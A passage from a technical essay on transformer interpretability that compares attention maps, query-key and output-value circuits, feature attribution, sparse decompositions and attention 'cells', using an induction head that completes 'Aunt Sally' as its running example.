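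None of the experiments described so far does all of this in a current language model. Friedman and colleagues tested hard attention only in their two-layer bracket model, and Huang and colleagues left language models to future work. Shafran and colleagues ran their steering experiments on larger models, but their regions were clusters of activations. The experiment that froze attention in GPT-2 Large did not replace any head's output with its winning token's value.

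## How regions compare with other accounts of attention

Researchers usually explain attention by plotting the weights, analysing a head's matrices, or splitting its scores into features that a person can recognise. None of these methods uses cells. Each is used to answer a different question, and they are easiest to compare on a single example, the induction head.

### How an induction head works

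An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers handle such repetitions with two heads in different layers, much as the string-copying model of Huang and colleagues does:

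1. At "Sally", a head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds a record of "Aunt" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query from "Aunt". The key at "Sally" contains the matching record, so "Sally" gets the highest score.
3. The induction head copies information about "Sally" to the current position, which raises the model's output score for "Sally".

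If the current token has no earlier copy, the induction head attends to the marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues also ran their model on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though random text has no pattern of which words usually go together.

The query at the second "Aunt" lies in the cell of "Sally", and a query with no match lies in the start marker's cell. The cell identifies the winning token, but we need other accounts to explain why that token matches the query and what the head copies from it.

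### Attention maps and the dispute over them

An attention map shades the text according to a head's weights $p_j$, showing which positions the head averages over for a given query. For the induction head, it would shade "Sally" darkly.

Many researchers used such maps more ambitiously, to show which words were responsible for a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this use, mainly on recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then apply a single attention step. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

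To test for agreement, they ranked the words twice, by attention weight and by how strongly the prediction responded to small changes in each word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. $\tau$ averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts on baseball and hockey. In a simpler model without the recurrent network, it was about 0.65 for both. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each word, so the weight on one word may reflect other words.

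Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the prediction the same. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

Different weights can easily give the same average. Suppose a prediction depends on the weighted average of three words' values, which are 2, 0 and −2. The weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.75, 0, 0.25)$ both give 1. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, which allows far more such combinations.

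In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, one of these models had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a measure with a maximum of 0.69.

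But the adversarial weights were less useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could support the same predictions.

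Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tests could not settle the dispute. On a news dataset, a model with equal weights scored 0.960 and one with learned attention scored 0.964, so the task hardly required learned attention. They conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but accept that the alternatives should make researchers cautious about treating it as the only faithful one.

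The task also affects how freely the weights can vary. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce different weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. An induction head's weights probably can't vary freely either, because moving weight from "Sally" to an unrelated word changes what the head copies.

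In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every transformer head. Like a distance penalty, this shifts the boundaries between those tokens and all others. Adding 2 raised the average attention to these tokens at a distance of five positions by 16 to 24%.

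GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama performed about the same as before. The effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama showed signs of harm, although each Llama result comes from only two random seeds. The change in attention was small in absolute terms, from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama. Dangal and Shakya did not check how much attention changed at the longer distances where they looked for an effect on behaviour. Their results suggest that attention averaged over all heads is a poor guide to behaviour, but changing the few heads that matter for a particular prediction could still have a large effect.

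Elhage and colleagues use induction heads to show that an attention map can be informative but also misleading. The map correctly shows that the head attended to "Sally", which explains the prediction, but it doesn't show that the head depends on an earlier head to find "Sally". The map also exaggerates the importance of the start marker when there is nothing to copy. They correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector.

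### Query-key and output-value circuits

Elhage and colleagues separate where a head looks from what it moves. With $M=W_QW_K^\top$ as before, and $W_O$ for the head's block of the output matrix, the two parts are

$$s_{ij}=x_iMx_j^\top,\qquad h_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O .$$

The first equation gives the scores, and the second gives what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues call the path through $M$ the query-key (QK) circuit and the path through $W_VW_O$ the output-value (OV) circuit. In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, the QK circuit gives the table of token scores described earlier. The OV circuit gives a second table, which shows how attending to a token changes the output score of every possible next token.

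For an induction head, the score includes a contribution from the previous-token head. Let $B$ be that head's product $W_VW_O$, and suppose it puts all its weight on the previous token. Ignoring other heads and normalisation, it changes the stream vector at position $j$ from $x_j$ to $x_j+x_{j-1}B$. If we ignore its effect on the query, the induction head's score becomes

$$s_{ij}=x_iMx_j^\top+x_iMB^\top x_{j-1}^\top .$$

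The second term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. When $j$ is the position of "Sally", it compares the current "Aunt" with the earlier "Aunt". An induction head therefore needs a product $MB^\top$ that gives high scores to matching tokens, and an OV circuit that raises the output score of the token the head attends to.

Elhage and colleagues checked both conditions with eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix maps some vector to a positive multiple of itself, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest matching or copying. In their two-layer model, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits. They call this strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens it should copy.

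The circuits also reveal mistakes that a map would not. In a one-layer model, a head might learn that "keep … in" often leads to "mind" and "keep … at" to "bay". Its effect is how much "in" or "at" attends to "keep", multiplied by how much "keep" raises the score of each possible next word. If "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models.

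Like the score tables, the OV tables are too large to read, with 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database. Feed-forward layers, which these models lack, contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A corrected calculation showed that two of the induction heads in the model they studied relied on a second early head, which attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account above is therefore simpler than the mechanism in that model.

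They also note that QK scores are not comparable between queries and there is no clear way to normalise them. Cells avoid this problem because they depend only on which token scores highest for a given query.

### Splitting a score into features

Tables of token pairs cover only the first layer of a deep model, so Kamath and colleagues use features instead. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and write each stream vector as a sum of feature directions $f_m$. If feature $m$ has strength $\alpha_m$ at the query position and feature $n$ has strength $\beta_n$ at the key position, then

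$$s=\sum_{m,n}\alpha_m\beta_n\,f_mMf_n^\top+r .$$

The remainder $r$ contains the terms that involve the autoencoder's bias or its reconstruction error. Each of the other terms pairs one query feature with one key feature. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and label the features by the texts that activate them.

The earlier method had shown only that the model predicts "Sally" because it attends to "Sally". The new method suggests that it attends there because the heads responsible combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. The heads that copied "Aunt" to "Sally" also used content, since most of their score came from pairing a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt", which is also active on words such as "Mr.".

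To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues selected the 3 to 10% of heads that contributed most to carrying "Sally" forward. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' keys at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending to "Sally".

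A similar experiment used the question of whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Both experiments changed specific features in specific heads, so they test an explanation far more directly than a change in average attention does.

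But these results come from individual prompts, so they do not show how often the method produces a correct explanation. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model recognised the right answer because of reconstruction errors. They also left out the effects of position, which probably matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

The method explains a single score, but an attention weight depends on all the scores together. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the scores of other names. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that kept another token from getting the highest score.

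### Sparse and low-rank decompositions

A single head may do several jobs, and several heads may share one. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by replacing an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only some of which are active at a time. The method, called Lorsa, gives each small head a one-dimensional output, which we can write as

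$$h_i=\Big(\sum_j p_{ij}\,x_j\cdot w\Big)\,u .$$

Here $w$ determines the number that the head takes from each token, and the head adds the average of those numbers to the stream along $u$. The convex hull of its projected values is therefore a line segment. Such a head still divides its queries into cells, but the winning token predicts one number instead of a whole vector.

Lorsa found cleaner and more specific versions of induction heads and attention sinks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also found a family of heads that each handle one arithmetic operation.

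Low-rank methods can also split the scores of an existing head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the joint space of queries and keys into low-rank parts that a person can interpret. The score is high when features of the query and the key align in one of these parts. If we write $M$ as a sum of low-rank matrices $M_1+\dots+M_R$, the score becomes $\sum_r x_iM_rx_j^\top$. For an induction head, one part might match names while another matches titles.

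A replacement layer is easier to interpret than the original, but it may not compute its output in the same way. Kamath and colleagues tried a related replacement for attention layers, but its errors accumulated from layer to layer until error terms dominated the explanations, so they used autoencoders on the residual stream instead. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University nevertheless replaced both kinds of layer, combining interpretable attention with replacements for the feed-forward layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes this work and provides the resulting circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. To show that such a graph describes the original model, we would have to make the changes it suggests in that model and check the results.

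### Why a boundary lies where it does

We can combine features with cells by applying the feature formula to a difference in scores. Tokens $a$ and $b$ tie where $q\cdot(k_a-k_b)=0$. If $\beta_n^a$ and $\beta_n^b$ are the strengths of feature $n$ at the two tokens, and we ignore position, then

$$q\cdot(k_a-k_b)=\sum_{m,n}\alpha_m(\beta_n^a-\beta_n^b)\,f_mMf_n^\top+(r_a-r_b).$$

A feature that is equally strong in both tokens' keys cancels. The remaining terms determine which side of the boundary the query falls on.

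Suppose the text about Aunt Sally also mentions a friend called Tom. The invented numbers below show the contributions to each score after division by the temperature.

| Contribution | Sally | Tom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any name | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The "any name" feature contributes 40% of the score for "Sally", but it doesn't affect the choice between "Sally" and "Tom". It does affect the boundary between "Sally" and a non-name such as "visiting". The features that explain the attention to "Sally" therefore depend on the token we compare it with. Taking differences between the highest-scoring token and its closest competitors would be one way to find the competitive effects that Kamath and colleagues currently look for by hand.

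We can also use the boundary to find how far the "aunt or uncle" feature must shrink before Tom overtakes Sally. If we multiply the feature by a factor $c$, Sally's score lead over Tom becomes $4c-0.5$, so Tom overtakes her when $c$ falls below 0.125. With only these two tokens, the lead also determines Sally's attention weight, which is 97% at $c=1$, 82% at $c=0.5$ and 38% at $c=0$.

We can calculate cells exactly from the keys, without an autoencoder or reconstruction error, and they take every competing token into account. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues relied on score differences between competing tokens, and it would be hard to derive a similar guarantee from a list of labelled features.

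Features describe a head better than regions do when the text changes. If the text mentions Aunt Clara instead of Aunt Sally, the keys and their cells change, but "look for the name of an aunt or uncle" still describes what the head does. That description may be incomplete, because Kamath and colleagues expect the same heads to play other roles in other texts.

Features also give a shorter description than regions when many heads work together. Su and Liu combine the cells of several heads into their common refinement, where each region fixes the winning token in every head. $N$ tokens and $H$ heads can produce up to $N^H$ such regions, or $10^{24}$ for eight heads and 1,000 tokens. Over $L$ layers, the maximum number of linear regions in their hard-attention model grows like $N^{HL}$, as long as there are fewer heads than stream dimensions. A trained model may use only a tiny fraction of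 these regions. But even the repetition of "Sally" involved at least a few per cent of Haiku's heads, and two features describe their common search more briefly than a separate set of boundaries for each head.

We don't have to choose between regions and features, as we do between polytopes and directions, because features can explain where each boundary lies. The table shows how all five accounts do on the four tests from the beginning.

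| Account | Prediction | Brevity | Causal effect | Transfer to new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Gives the weights, but the output also depends on the values | One number per token for each head and query | Mixed: very different weights often left the predictions of recurrent networks unchanged | Poor: each text needs a new map |
| QK and OV circuits | Exact for one-layer models without feed-forward layers or normalisation | Short formulas, but tables with billions of entries | Matrix checks support the induction mechanism | Good for induction heads, which also worked on repeated random tokens |
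| Feature attribution | Exact for scores if we include the remainder; weights also require the other tokens' scores | Good when a few terms dominate | Strong in single prompts: removing features stopped the repetition of "Sally" | Features apply to new texts, but a head's role may change |
| Sparse or low-rank decomposition | Approximate when it replaces a layer | Simple parts, but possibly thousands of them | Requires tests in the original model | The same parts apply to every text |
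| Attention cells | Exact for the winner, but good for the output only when the winner dominates | At most $N$ cells for one head, but up to $N^H$ regions for $H$ heads | Weak so far: freezing attention in GPT-2 Large hardly changed the jumps in its output | Poor without a rule for finding the new keys |
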